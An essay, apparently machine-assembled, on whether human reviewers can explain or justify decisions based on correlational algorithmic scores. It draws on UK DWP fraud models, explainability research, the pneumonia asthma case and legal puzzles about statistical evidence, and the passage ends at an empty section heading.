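# Human review of algorithmic decisions based on correlation: can it supply the missing explanation?

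## How algorithmic scores are made and where the human reviewer comes in

In human review of algorithmic decisions, a person checks a computer system's recommendation about somebody, and may change it, before it takes effect. Banks, employers, welfare offices and courts use such systems to help decide who gets a loan, a job interview, a benefit payment or bail. The recommendation usually rests on a score, which is a numerical estimate or ranking for one person, such as their risk of failing to repay a loan. Many scores come from correlations in large sets of past records. A correlation is a statistical association between two things, whether or not one causes the other. It can predict well even when nobody knows why it holds, and with more complex models nobody can say exactly how a particular score was produced either. Laws and official policies commonly respond by requiring a human reviewer,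 on the assumption that the reviewer can supply the missing explanation or manage without it.

Welfare agencies are now extending the practice. American states are turning to AI to catch mistakes in food-stamp applications, according to Marketplace's *States are betting on AI to catch SNAP errors* (2026). In Britain, the Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) is testing a model that picks out Universal Credit claims for review. Universal Credit is the main benefit for people on low incomes or out of work. The department says in IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews* (2026) that staff will make all the decisions.

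### From old records to a decision

An older DWP system shows the whole path of such a decision. People who claim Universal Credit can ask for an advance to live on until their first regular payment. In the financial year 2024–25, the department paid 1.4 million advances, worth £0.8 billion. Some requests are fraudulent, and DWP's *Universal Credit Advances Model*, a transparency record from December 2025, describes how the department looks for them.

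The department trained a classifier on past requests with recorded outcomes. A classifier is a program that sorts cases into two classes, here high risk and not high risk. For each new request, the model uses the details of the claim to calculate a probability of fraud, which is the score. If the score is above a cut-off, a DWP employee looks at the available information and approves or declines the advance. A claimant can appeal against a refusal in the ordinary way.

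Someone has to choose the cut-off before any reviewer opens a file, because no statistic determines it. A lower cut-off catches more fraud but also flags more honest people. Whoever sets it has to decide how many checks the staff can manage and how much worse it is to miss a fraudulent request than to delay a legitimate one.

Unusually, DWP does not show its employees the score or tell them that the model sent the case, and it mixes in control cases to guard against bias. Employees can hardly defer to a score they have not seen, but they also cannot cite it. Their reasons for a refusal have to come from the file, so those reasons can explain the refusal without explaining why the department stopped this request and let others through.

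The department's measure of success also needs a second look. In DWP's *Universal Credit Advances Model* (2025), a fairness assessment of the same system, a referral counts as correct if the employee went on to refuse payment. By that measure the model finds fraud about three times as well as random selection does. The yardstick, though, is another human decision, and the old outcomes in the training records presumably include many like it. If employees wrongly refused some honest claimants, their refusals would make the model look better and would help train the next version to pick out similar people. The direct savings are modest in any case: less than £5 million over three years, from about 7,000 high-risk requests that staff rejected, according to a letter from the department's top official in Civil Service World's *What is the cost of DWP's UC anti-fraud algorithm?*

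Some systems turn the score into a recommended action before it reaches the reviewer. Tschiatschek, Stamboliev and colleagues (2024), in *Challenging the Human-in-the-loop in Algorithmic Decision-making*, discuss employment services that estimate a jobseeker's chance of finding work from features such as age, gender and care duties. The system uses this estimate to recommend, for example, whether to fund a training course, and an official who knows the labour market but not the algorithm makes the final choice. The estimate alone would not be enough to make that choice, because a poor chance of finding work might be a reason to pay for the course or to spend the money on somebody else.

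### Learning without a theory of causes

Suppose a benefits office wants to find claims with serious errors and has records of many old claims that its staff checked. Each record includes some facts about the claimant (age, household, type of work) and whether staff found an error. A programmer could write rules by hand, such as checking everyone who reports no rent. *The Intuitive Appeal of Explainable Machines* (Selbst and Barocas, 2018) describes how machine learning uses examples instead of handwritten rules. In training, an algorithm searches the examples for relationships that might serve as a basis for decisions.

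In a simple model, each fact about a claim has a weight. The computer starts with arbitrary weights, estimates the chance of an error in each old claim, compares the estimates with the known results, and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the mismatch. It repeats this until the fit stops improving. The office then tests the model on old claims left out of the training, because a model can fit the cases it was trained on and still predict new ones poorly.

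Suppose the staff had found errors in 10% of old claims from people with irregular working hours and in 4% of the rest. Other things being equal, the model puts more weight on irregular hours, and every new claimant with such hours gets a higher score. Nobody has to know why the error rates differ. People whose hours change may find it hard to report their income. Or the office's form may have only a single box for weekly pay, in which case the office is causing the errors. Or inspectors may have checked these claims more thoroughly and so found more errors. The recorded numbers, and therefore the model, would be the same in each case.

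The Psychology of Technology Institute's *Explainable AI and the Nature of Understanding* (2019) borrows an example from Elizabeth Holm in which an engineer and an AI system may both learn to predict whether a bridge will collapse, but only the engineer can explain the prediction in physical terms. The explanation is useful because someone who knows why a pattern holds has some idea of when it will stop. If the benefits office redesigns its form, the link between irregular hours and errors may disappear, but the model will keep raising the scores of people with irregular hours until somebody retrains it.

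### Four questions inside one request

A claimant who has lost a payment and asks for an explanation may want any of several things. The computer scientist Ed Felten sorted some of them out in Princeton CITP's *What does it mean to ask for an "explainable" algorithm?* (2017). His categories, with one addition, give four questions:

1. How did the model reach this score?
2. Why does the pattern it uses hold in the world?
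3. Does the pattern fit this person?
4. Is it a permissible ground for treating them this way?

Explaining how the model reached the score means identifying which facts went in and what the model did with them. Complexity makes this difficult. Selbst and Barocas call a model inscrutable when its rules are too numerous, complex and interdependent for a person to follow. Felten is not very worried about this, because one can always run the model again with the claimant a year older or $1,000 a year better off and see whether the result changes. A reader of his post objected that some models' results jump unpredictably, so one can't infer the result for an extra $501 from the results for an extra $500 and an extra $1,000.

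Even a perfectly transparent model may not explain why the pattern holds in the world. Felten imagines a lender that considers the colour of people's socks because impeccable studies show that it correlates with default. No one can make sense of this model, although everyone can see what it does. Selbst and Barocas call such patterns nonintuitive. They also warn against blaming correlation itself, since the causes of human behaviour can be just as strange, and the familiar causal stories that people prefer may be false. The reason for the pattern still matters in the benefits office, because if the form produces the errors, the remedy is a better form, and extra checks on shift workers penalise them for the office's mistake.

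Felten's list does not separately include whether the pattern fits the person being scored, though one of his readers raised a similar point. The reader complained that someone who missed payments while in hospital gets the same credit score as someone who spent the money in Las Vegas. An error rate of 10% among people with irregular hours means that 90% of them filed claims without serious errors. A claimant who has kept every payslip is probably among the 90%, but the score cannot reflect the payslips if the model did not use them as an input.

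Good answers to the other questions don't settle whether the pattern is a permissible ground. A postcode, for example, may predict errors and also correlate with race. DWP found that its advances model flagged foreign nationals more often than British ones, while staff refused flagged requests from both groups at equivalent rates. So a larger share of foreign claimants had their requests delayed, typically by a day, and then approved. The department saw little cause for concern but committed to retraining the model. Whether it may delay foreign claimants more often is a legal and moral question that these statistics can't answer.

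Felten also lists secrecy, and treats it as an institutional problem in which somebody knows the answer but will not give it. DWP, for instance, withholds the design of its model and the data behind it. Secrecy makes all four questions harder to answer, but publishing everything would fully answer only the question about machinery, and only if the model were simple enough to follow.

The four questions concern both explanation and justification. An explanation is an account of how or why something came about, while a justification is an account of why a decision rests on good and permissible grounds. People conflate the two, partly because courts do. Felten observes that a judge who is asked to explain a sentence will give a justification. An aching knee may have influenced the sentence, but the judge will not list it among the reasons and may sincerely believe that it played no part. With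 a model, one can trace the causes of a decision in detail and still have no justification for it. Zerilli notes in *Explaining Machine Learning Decisions* that in most research on explainable AI, explanations are nevertheless meant to help people judge whether an automated decision is justified.

The explainability gap is the difference between what people know about a score and what they would need to know to justify a decision based on it. A printout of every weight in the model closes part of this gap for a caseworker, but it does not show why irregular hours correlate with errors, whether this claimant made one, or whether the office should use working hours at all.

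### Gates, switches and people who set the aims

How much of the gap a person could close depends partly on their place in the decision process. A human in the loop must approve, change or reject each output before it takes effect. Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, propose testing for this by asking whether the system could still produce a decision without the person. If it couldn't, the person is a gate, and in the loop. If the system runs by default and the person can step in to stop or alter it, the person is a switch, and "on the loop". For example, a manager who has to sign each rejection is a gate. If rejections go out unless the manager objects within the hour, the manager is a switch, and rejections go out even if the manager hasn't seen them.

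Supervision on the loop can be looser still. Somebody may watch the system as it runs, or read the logs once a week, after the decisions have been made. Others set limits beforehand and revise them based on results. *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (2025) uses the term human in command for people who determine how a system works at a high level, and human out of the loop for setups designed to run without human input. Tschiatschek and colleagues similarly distinguish the official who decides cases from the politician or regulator who adopts the system for some larger purpose, such as lower unemployment. They point out that the two can work against each other, because officials who are free to depart from the recommendations can undo that purpose.

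Reviewers in the two positions can also answer different questions. A supervisor who reads monthly totals can notice that the model flags foreign nationals unusually often, but does not know whether a given claimant filled in the form correctly. The caseworker can check that in the file but never sees the totals.

A person can be in the loop without overseeing anything, as Baum and Laux remark of someone who clicks "approve" every time. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees data protection in the EU's own institutions, makes a similar point in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025): if an operator accepts an output mainly because a machine produced it, the process is equivalent to an automated one. The EDPS cites a risk tool that police in Durham, England, introduced in 2017. Officers had the final say over suspects but frequently followed the tool's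 rating. This is weaker evidence of deference than it looks, because officers may have examined the cases and agreed with the ratings.

### The benefits office in numbers

The imagined benefits office receives 10,000 claims, 500 of which contain serious errors. The model flags 1,000 claims, 300 of them correctly, and every flagged claim goes to a caseworker.

| | Serious error | No serious error | Total |
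|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 300 | 700 | 1,000 |
| Not flagged | 200 | 8,800 | 9,000 |
| Total | 500 | 9,500 | 10,000 |

The model flags 1,000 claims, and 300 of them (30%) contain errors. It is useful by the usual standards, since only 5% of claims picked at random would contain errors, making a flagged claim six times as likely to have one. But the model also wrongly flags 700 people, so a caseworker who judged every flagged case correctly would have to clear the claimant seven times out of ten.

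The model does not flag another 200 faulty claims, so even a careful caseworker will not find them. In Baum and Laux's terms, the caseworker is a gate for a tenth of the claims, and the other 9,000 pass without one. Official assurances can obscure this. DWP says its advances model always involves a human decision, but in the same record it mentions requests that are "approved automatically". In October 2026 the department told Parliament that it uses no AI or machine-learning model to refer claims "directly for fraud investigation" (UK Parliament, *Social Security Benefits*, 2026). That wording does not rule out a model that sends a request to an employee for a check before payment.

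A success rate of 30% is reasonable for an invented example. DWP introduced an algorithm for housing benefit after a pilot in which two out of three "high risk" cases involved the wrong amount of benefit, according to *DWP algorithm mistakenly flags 200,000 people for possible fraud and error* (2024) by the British privacy group Big Brother Watch. The Guardian's *DWP algorithm wrongly flags 200,000 people for possible fraud and error* (2024) reported from official figures that, over three years of real use, however, two-thirds of the flagged claims were legitimate and more than 200,000 people had wrongly faced investigation.

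If the caseworkers in the imagined office make no mistakes, they correct 300 claims, clear 700 people after some delay, and leave 200 errors in place. If they confirm every flag, the office wrongs 700 people and still misses the 200 errors, so it decides 900 claims wrongly. Paying all 10,000 claims as submitted would have produced only 500 mistakes.

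## Rules too complex to follow and patterns no one can account for

The caseworkers in the benefits office have to tell 300 faulty claims from 700 sound ones, and it would help them to know why the model flagged each claim. Selbst and Barocas describe several obstacles to getting that explanation. An organisation may hide the fact that it scores people, or admit to the scoring but hide the method. Even if it publishes its source code, most people cannot read it. These problems are real, but they predate machine learning. A bank manager can keep a rule of thumb private, and most people need help with a tax code. An expert with full access would face neither problem, but might still find the model inscrutable or its patterns nonintuitive.

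### Running a model in one's head

Selbst and Barocas judge whether a model is too complex by its simulatability, a test from computer science. Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, suggests that to understand a model fully, a person should be able to take its inputs and settings and work through every calculation in a reasonable time. A caseworker who can say what score a new claim will get passes the test, while one who knows only that irregular hours raise the score passes part of it. Selbst and Barocas call a model inscrutable when it is too complex for anyone to work through in this way.

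Linearity is one of four properties that affect how easily a person can simulate a rule. Suppose the office takes two points off a claimant's risk score for each year at the same address. This relationship is linear, so a caseworker who has seen a few scores can work out the rest. Now suppose the first late payslip adds one point and each one after that adds twice as many as the last. That rule is just as short, but few people would guess that the twentieth late payslip alone adds 524,288 points.

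At least more late payslips always mean a higher score. A relationship that always runs in one direction is monotonic, and anyone who knows the direction can predict whether a change will raise or lower the score without calculating it. A real credit scorecard, which Winnie Taylor described in 1980 and Selbst and Barocas quote, was not monotonic. Applicants who had lived at their address for less than six months got 39 points, and more points meant a better risk. Those who had been there between six months and a year and five months got 30, and the next group, up to three years and five months, got 27. Applicants could not get back to 39 until they had stayed for seven and a half years. The scorecard was also discontinuous, meaning that a tiny change in the input could make the result jump. Someone who delayed applying by a week, and so passed the six-month mark, lost nine points. A clerk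 could have memorised the scale but could not have worked out any line from the others.

The fourth property is dimensionality, or the number of variables, which causes the most trouble when the variables interact. Irregular hours might raise the score of people who live alone, lower it for couples, and make no difference to anyone who has just moved. A caseworker then can't learn what irregular hours do without considering the other facts at the same time. Graeme Halford and colleagues tested how many interacting variables people can handle in *How many variables can humans process?* (2005). They asked 30 academics to complete written descriptions of bar graphs that showed interacting variables. Accuracy and speed fell significantly between three variables and four, and the University of Queensland (2005) reported one comment at the four-variable stage as "Everything fell apart and I had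 to go back". With five variables, the academics did no better than chance.

A model that only adds up points avoids this problem, because a person can deal with each fact separately, but it can still include too many facts to follow. Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, asked people to guess the prices an additive model would predict for New York apartments. Some participants saw a model with two facts and their weights, some saw one with eight, and others saw the same models with the weights hidden. Participants did best with the visible two-fact model and worst with the visible eight-fact model, where they did even worse than people who saw no weights. The participants were laypeople recruited online, and a caseworker who used the same eight weights every day would probably do better.

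One case is often easier to follow than the whole model. Lipton gives the example of a decision tree, which sorts cases through a series of questions. A tree with 20 yes-or-no questions along every route has more than a million endpoints, but a caseworker needs only 20 answers to trace how one claimant reached theirs. The caseworker may still have no idea what would have happened to the claimant's neighbour. Lipton also doubts that any type of model is readable by nature, since a deep tree or a long list of rules can be harder to follow than a compact neural network, a type of model usually considered opaque. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) defines simulatability much as Lipton does, and its experiments limit the depth of standard decision trees to keep them simulatable.

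Selbst and Barocas admit that simulation is an undemanding standard, because someone can predict what a model will do without knowing why. Researchers commonly test people's understanding by asking them to predict an AI system's hidden decision, but *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026) distinguishes this ability from making good decisions with the system's help. The apartment experiments show the difference. One of the test apartments had one bedroom and three bathrooms, and the model priced it far too high because it added $350,000 per bathroom. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues found that people who could see the model's weights corrected this price less than people who could not. The detail seems to have distracted them from the odd layout, because the gap between the groups almost disappeared when a note on the screen pointed out the layout.

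### A rule that anyone can read

The legal scholar Paul Ohm, whom Selbst and Barocas quote, predicts an age of "the impossible-to-understand reason". In that age, he says, marketers will choose which shoes to advertise to people based on the fruit they usually eat for breakfast, and police will identify the group in a park most likely to cause trouble based on how they wear their hair or how far apart they walk.

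Not much depends on a shoe advertisement. But a lender might find a similar pattern, and its whole model could then be two lines long:

> If the applicant usually eats melon for breakfast, refuse the loan.
> Otherwise, grant it.

Suppose a lender's records show that melon eaters defaulted twice as often as other people, and the pattern holds in new records. A reviewer can apply this rule in a second and check grocery receipts to confirm that the applicant buys melon. But if the applicant asks what melon has to do with repaying a loan, the reviewer can only answer that melon eaters default more often. The reviewer also can't make a sensible exception, because nobody knows what would make this applicant different from other melon eaters.

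Selbst and Barocas chose the word "nonintuitive" for such cases, in which people have no expectations to reason from, as with a link between melon and debt. A counterintuitive finding contradicts what people expect, and an unintuitive one surprises them but makes sense once explained.

Many Americans reject such rules even when told that the statistics are sound. Kiviat (2021), in *Which Data Fairly Differentiate?*, surveyed 1,095 adults about data that car insurers and lenders might use, and told them that each type helped to predict claims or defaults. About three-quarters still thought it unfair for a car insurer to use grocery shopping records. Three-quarters thought it fair for the insurer to use speeding tickets, but only a third thought the same of a lender. When respondents explained why they thought something was fair, a few mentioned the statistics, but far more described how they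 thought the world worked, for example that someone who doesn't pay the television bill may not repay a loan.

### What a cause would add

Critics often complain that such rules rest on "mere correlation", but Selbst and Barocas think they are really objecting to correlations that fit no familiar causal story. Paying the television bill is also only correlated with repaying a loan, yet people object to it much less.

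The survey supports this diagnosis only in part. When Kiviat's respondents called a practice unfair, they mainly complained that the data lumped together people who deserved different treatment. They understood why frequent moves might be a bad sign, but someone may move because of an eviction or a better job. One respondent said of driving at night that a person might "work 3rd shift or be a drug dealer". Respondents split almost evenly on whether lenders should count past addresses, with 36% calling it fair and 37% unfair.

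Policymakers reacted similarly to the use of credit scores in car insurance, the subject of Kiviat's earlier study, *The Moral Limits of Predictive Practices* (2019). According to a summary on The Society Pages, a sociology website, they objected when the results clashed with their ideas of good and bad behaviour, not because the predictions were mysterious. They wanted exceptions for people whose credit had suffered after, for example, the death of a spouse. This summary seems too simple. Although a familiar story helped, policymakers also wanted an acceptable causal link between credit and claims, according to Kiviat's own later account.

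True causes can be as strange as correlations, since a person's mood, sleep and last meal may all affect what they do. Selbst and Barocas argue that in such cases the only advantage of a causal model would be more reliable predictions. But even a strange cause can also give a reviewer something to look for in the file. Suppose claims filed after nine in the evening contain more errors, and an engineer traces this to an unexpected cause, a nightly backup that sometimes wipes the last box on the form. Caseworkers who know this can open an evening claim and check the last box. If the answer is there, the late hour is no reason for suspicion. If they knew only the correlation, they could confirm only that the claim came in late.

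Causal knowledge also helps people see how others might game a score. Kroll (2018), in *The Fallacy of Inscrutability*, imagines a credit model that uses the quality of applicants' clothes, which correlates with income. Good clothes don't make anyone creditworthy, and applicants who learned what the model used could borrow better ones. Real credit scores have a milder form of this weakness. Lipton notes that people can improve their debt ratio by asking for higher credit limits while spending the same amount, which leaves them no better able to repay.

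A reviewer can easily mistake a visible weight for a cause. In another of Lipton's examples, a model may associate vaccination with a higher or lower risk of flu, depending on whether its inputs also include signs of old age, infancy or a weak immune system. A reviewer who saw only the weight for vaccination could confidently give the wrong explanation for it.

### Where intuition runs out

People usually rely on intuition to decide whether a model's rules are acceptable. Selbst and Barocas call intuition the bridge from explanation to evaluation, and it can work very well because people can draw on knowledge that isn't in the model's training data. That is how experts could tell that something was wrong with a pneumonia model that treated asthma as a sign of lower risk. In another well-known case, a program for telling wolves from huskies relied on whether there was snow in the picture.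 Anyone can see that snow isn't part of a wolf and guess how the mistake came about. This kind of check is also part of official guidance to American banks, which the Federal Reserve advised in 2011 to use expert judgement to confirm that their models' results make sense.

People can also easily find an intuitive explanation for a correlation, whichever way it runs. While writing about the wolves, Selbst and Barocas disagreed about which animal had appeared in the snow and had to look it up. They concluded that the story would have been just as convincing the other way round. They also discuss a study in which employees who had installed a web browser that did not come with their computer stayed longer in their jobs. An executive at the company involved said this showed that they were informed consumers who had made an active choice. That may be right, but if they had left sooner, someone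 could have said that people who look for a better browser are also more likely to look for a better job.

People have no intuitive explanation for something like the melon rule, so they fall back on a default. Engineers who inspect a model for obvious mistakes tend to leave in the patterns that are merely strange. Some legal scholars would take them out. James Grimmelmann and Daniel Westreich imagine a hiring model that uses musical taste, which correlates both with job performance and with membership of a legally protected group. They would presume that the model is really using group membership unless the employer can show otherwise. Selbst and Barocas reply that an unknown trait might affect both taste and performance, in which case the pattern could be legitimate even though no one can explain it. The choice of default decides who should bear the risk when a pattern can't be explained.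 The engineers' default would let the melon rule through, and the scholars' would discard some sound patterns along with the bad ones.

The strange patterns can't be waved away as a few awkward leftovers, because much of the value of machine learning lies in finding relationships that people would have missed. If caseworkers could have thought of every pattern themselves, the office might not have needed a model. Their intuition is therefore most useful for the rules that they could most easily have written by hand. (Selbst and Barocas would have developers document why they built a system as they did.)

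Biologists have a similar problem. *Epistemic Control and the Normativity of Machine Learning-Based Science* (2026) explains that models in biology perform better with more features, but larger models are harder to turn into the mechanistic explanations biologists look for. This need not matter if the task is only to classify. A lender is also only classifying people, but an applicant who is refused can reasonably ask for a reason.

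### Whether anyone has to accept an inscrutable model

Kroll argues that no system is inscrutable by nature. People build software for a purpose and decide when it is good enough to use. They can therefore say what they wanted, which alternatives they considered and how they tested the result, even if they can't trace every output. Outsiders can also learn a lot by comparing what goes into a system with what comes out. The news organisation ProPublica did this with COMPAS, a tool that American courts use to estimate whether arrested people will be arrested again. It found that the tool wrongly rated black people as high risk nearly twice as often as white people. If the people affected still cannot get answers, Kroll blames the balance of power between them and the system's owners. He calls it malpractice for an organisation to run a learning algorithm on its data without asking what the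 results should capture, because that organisation has chosen not to understand its own system.

Credit scoring gives him some support. Selbst and Barocas observe that modern credit models seem to avoid the complexity of the old scorecard, probably because American law makes lenders give reasons for refusals. Lipton reports that the credit-scoring company FICO has cited interpretability as a reason for using logistic regression, a fairly simple method based on weighted sums. Lending may be an easy case, though, because past payments are an obvious guide to future ones. A model for finding errors in benefit claims may have no equally obvious guide.

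Kroll concedes that the inner workings of learned models are generally hard to understand, and that mathematical limits prevent anyone from fully analysing some software. His remedies are mainly for the people who commission, design and run a system, while a caseworker has to work with whatever model the office bought. From good records of its design and testing, the caseworker could learn what the model is for and how often its flags are right, but not why it flagged a particular claim. *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (2026) points out that reliability concerns a model's overall track record rather than individual decisions.

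Understanding the design of the melon rule also doesn't make the pattern less strange. Kroll would not consider a good record enough to justify the rule. He says that evaluators should reject the clothing model even though the correlation may be strong, and he wants developers to look for robust mechanisms, especially causal ones. By that standard, the lender should have dropped the melon rule before using it on any applicant. If the lender keeps the rule, the reviewer still has to tell people that melon eaters default more often.

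## When a correlation is a good enough ground for a decision about one person

The lender knows that melon eaters default twice as often as other people, but not why. A correlation usually arises in one of five ways, and some are much safer to rely on than others.

| Source of the correlation | How it could produce the melon pattern | What would end the pattern |
|---|---|---|
| Direct cause | Melon costs so much that people who eat it daily run short of money | Cheaper melon |
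| Common cause | Night work puts people off a cooked breakfast and also makes their income unsteady | Steadier pay for night work |
| Proxy | Melon is popular in a town where the main factory has closed | New jobs in the town, or a fashion for melon elsewhere |
| Selection in the data | The lender ran a stall at a fruit market and approved people there without checking their income | Checking everyone's income |
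| Chance | The lender tested hundreds of foods, and some were bound to stand out | A new set of records |

The rows overlap because a proxy usually works through some cause. Chance is the easiest explanation to rule out. If the lender tries 1,000 irrelevant foods with a test that passes 5% of meaningless patterns, about 50 foods will seem to predict default. Only two or three of those will pass a second test on new records.

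Such tests can miss selection however often they are repeated, because new records have the same fault if the organisation collects them in the same way. The benefits office found errors in 10% of claims from people with irregular hours and 4% of the rest. Suppose the true rate was 10% in both groups, but inspectors checked the first group thoroughly and found every error, while quick checks on everybody else caught only two in five. The records would show 10% and 4%, and so would next year's. The model would do well on those records but wrongly treat people with irregular hours as more likely to make mistakes.

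A real pattern can still fail in a new population. If buying expensive melon leaves people short of money, the pattern should hold wherever prices and wages are similar. But if the purchase is only a proxy, a lender that opens a branch far from the closed factory should expect it to stop working. Katsikopoulos and Canellas make this point in *Decoding human behavior with big data* about the program that recognised wolves by the snow. It will fail on wolves without snow, and the people who trust it won't know why it failed or how to fix it unless they have at least a rough theory of how wolves and dogs differ.

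Changing how people are treated can also break a correlation. If the lender persuaded its night workers to eat porridge, their incomes would be as unsteady as before, but their breakfasts would no longer predict anything.

### Umbrellas and rain dances

Sometimes a decision doesn't depend on knowing the cause. Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues (2015), in *Prediction Policy Problems*, compare a person who sees clouds and wonders whether to take an umbrella with one who faces a drought and wonders whether to pay for a rain dance. The first person needs only a good forecast, while the second needs to know whether dancing causes rain.

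They put the difference into a formula. X₀ is the action, Y is the outcome (here, rain), and π is the payoff, which can depend on both. A small change in the action changes the payoff by

dπ/dX₀ = ∂π/∂X₀ + (∂π/∂Y × ∂Y/∂X₀)

The term ∂π/∂X₀ is the action's direct value at a given level of rain, so calculating it requires predicting the rain. The part in brackets is the action's effect on the rain multiplied by the value of a change in rain. This part is zero for umbrellas because they don't affect the weather. A rain dance has no direct value, so any value it has must come from its effect on the rain.

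If a person would pay $1 to avoid carrying an umbrella and $5 to stay dry in the rain, they are better off carrying one whenever the chance of rain is above 20%, whatever causes the rain. A lender can set a credit score cut-off in the same way.

The paper's main example is hip and knee replacement under Medicare, the American public health insurance for older people. Recovery takes months, so the operation does little for a patient who dies within the year. Kleinberg and colleagues used 3,305 facts from insurance claims to predict who would die between one and twelve months after surgery. They left out deaths in the first month because the operation itself might have caused them. Over the period studied, 4.2% of all patients died, compared with 24% of the tenth with the highest predicted risk.

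They calculated that offering those operations to other eligible patients would avoid 10,512 futile operations across Medicare, but would also postpone surgery for 38,533 people who would have lived. So even with a useful forecast and the right kind of problem, between three and four survivors would have to wait for each futile operation avoided. A better forecast could not settle whether that is acceptable.

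Kleinberg and colleagues count lending among their prediction problems, and checking benefit claims seems to be one too, because opening a file doesn't change whether the claim contains an error. To prevent errors, though, the office has to know whether its form causes them. Lending can involve both prediction and causation. If a lender responds to a poor score by charging more interest, the higher payments may push the borrower into default, and a forecast based on loans at ordinary rates no longer applies.

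Even when a forecast is all anyone needs, gaps in the records can cause problems. A lender learns about repayment only from the people it lent to, and a court learns how people behave on bail only from those it released. *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, a study of bail by Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues, therefore includes unbiased estimates of what would have happened under other decisions among the things that make a predictive model valuable.

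### The asthma rule

A hospital's records show how patients fared with the care they received. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes a mid-1990s project to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the others as outpatients. The most accurate models were neural networks, but another program, which produced readable rules, learned that pneumonia patients with a history of asthma were less likely to die than the others.

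The pattern was real, because doctors usually sent these patients straight to intensive care, where treatment worked so well that fewer of them died. Without hospital care, they would have been in much more danger than other people.

Suppose, for illustration, that 11% of all the patients died, and that 20% of patients with asthma would die at home but only 5% in intensive care. The records show only the 5% death rate. A model trained on them gives people with asthma a low risk score, the hospital sends them home, and 20% of them die. Testing the model on old cases would not have revealed the problem, because the patients with asthma in those cases had also been in intensive care.

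Asking whether the link was causal might not have helped either. Asthma did lower the death rate, in the sense that doctors acted on it. A reviewer could have established this and still sent the patients home, because the effect depended on the decision that the score was meant to guide.

To catch the mistake, a reviewer had to know four things:

- The model counted asthma as a good sign.
- Asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous.
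- The patients with asthma in the records had received unusually intensive care.
- The hospital would now use the score to decide who got such care.

The project included programmers, who could see the rule but might not know how the hospital treated asthma, and doctors, who knew asthma was dangerous but might never have seen the rule. According to *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, an abstract for a talk about the case, the team asked the doctors about the pattern at its next meeting, and after some thought they said it was probably true. They added that people with asthma pay more attention to their breathing and probably seek help sooner. That benefit would remain even if the hospital stopped admitting them, so the records could not show how much of their low death rate was due to intensive care.

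The project's researchers decided not to use the neural networks on patients. They could have corrected the networks for asthma, but nobody could tell what else the networks had learned. For example, the networks might have rated pregnant women as low risk because doctors treated these women aggressively too. The caution was reasonable, because when Caruana and colleagues later trained a readable model on 9,847 patients from the project, they found the asthma rule again and two similar ones that the original team had missed. Chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain also appeared to lower the risk of death.

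They suspected that early and aggressive care explained these patterns as well, but had not confirmed it. They were also unsure why the risk jumped at age 67 and again at 86. Retirement might explain the jump at 67. The jump at 86 might reflect doctors treating very old patients differently, or it might be an accident of the data. They could see these patterns because the model was readable, but they would have had to look outside it to explain them.

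Even repairing the model took judgement. The weight for asthma could be set to zero, or an expert could change it to a positive number. Zero would mean that asthma makes no difference, which the doctors knew to be false. But the right positive number was hard to estimate from the data, because so few patients with asthma had gone without intensive care.

In *Friends Don't Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models*, Caruana (2022) calls the original model correct for actuarial use. A health insurer wants to know how many patients will die under the usual care, and people with asthma do get the usual care, so the model needs no repair for this purpose. The hospital, by contrast, would have used the predictions to change patients' care, which could have changed their risk of dying.

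### The gatecrasher

Even when a correlation is stable, the records are sound, and the organisation needs only a forecast, it may be wrong to decide about one person from a statistic about many. The philosopher L. Jonathan Cohen published the best-known puzzle on this subject in 1977. Schauer (2021) quotes it in full in *Statistical Evidence and the Problem of Specification*.

A rodeo has 1,000 spectators, but only 499 of them paid. There were no tickets, and nobody saw who climbed over the fence. The organisers sue one spectator for the price of admission. The probability that this person did not pay is 50.1%, and a civil court requires only that a claim be more likely true than false, so the organisers should win. By the same reasoning, they could win against all 1,000 spectators, including the 499 who paid. Cohen thought it obviously unjust for the spectator to lose.

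*Statistical Evidence, Sensitivity, and the Legal Value of Knowledge* (Enoch, Spectre and Fisher, 2012) compares two lawsuits over a bus accident. In one, a witness who is right about 70% of the time identifies the bus as belonging to the Blue Bus Company. In the other, there is no witness, but the company owns 70% of the buses in the area. A court will accept the witness and will usually reject the market share, although the chance of error is 30% either way. The narrow margin therefore doesn't explain why relying on the market share is troubling.

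The benefits office can face the same problem. Its model is right for only 30% of the claims it flags, which is enough to justify a check but little else. Suppose the office buys a better model that is right for 80% of the claims it flags, and this model flags a courier with irregular hours. May a caseworker refuse the courier's claim because of the score alone?

Schauer (2021) raises a difficulty that arises before any theory of evidence applies, which is that courts don't try people for an unspecified wrong. The organisers would have to accuse the spectator of one particular entry without payment, and the chance that the spectator was responsible for that entry is 1 in 1,000. Schauer accepts that this doesn't settle the bus case, in which the accident is specific and only the owner is unknown. The courier's caseworker has a similar problem. An 80% chance of a serious error somewhere in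 the claim could be divided among income, rent and household so that no single one is more likely to be wrong than right.

Di Bello, Cangiotti and Loi (2026), in *Profiling vs. Case-specific Evidence*, make a related argument with probabilities. Suppose that people with earlier convictions commit 80% of the burglaries in an area but are only 1% of its population. A conviction then multiplies the odds that someone is a burglar by about 80. But the same multiplier may not apply to the odds that they carried out a particular burglary, committed in daylight, in a rich street, with sophisticated lock-picking. The figures cover burglaries in general, and the people who commit burglaries like that one may have quite different backgrounds.

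Di Bello and colleagues conjecture that this is partly why profiles cause less unease in bail hearings, where the judge asks whether a person will commit any offence at all. Credit scores should be easier to defend for the same reason, because the lender wants to know about any default and accuses nobody. The courier's score falls in between. The office trained the model on the outcomes of individual claims, so the prediction concerns this claim. That makes it more specific than a burglar's profile, but it still does not identify a false statement.

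### What could connect the evidence to the courier

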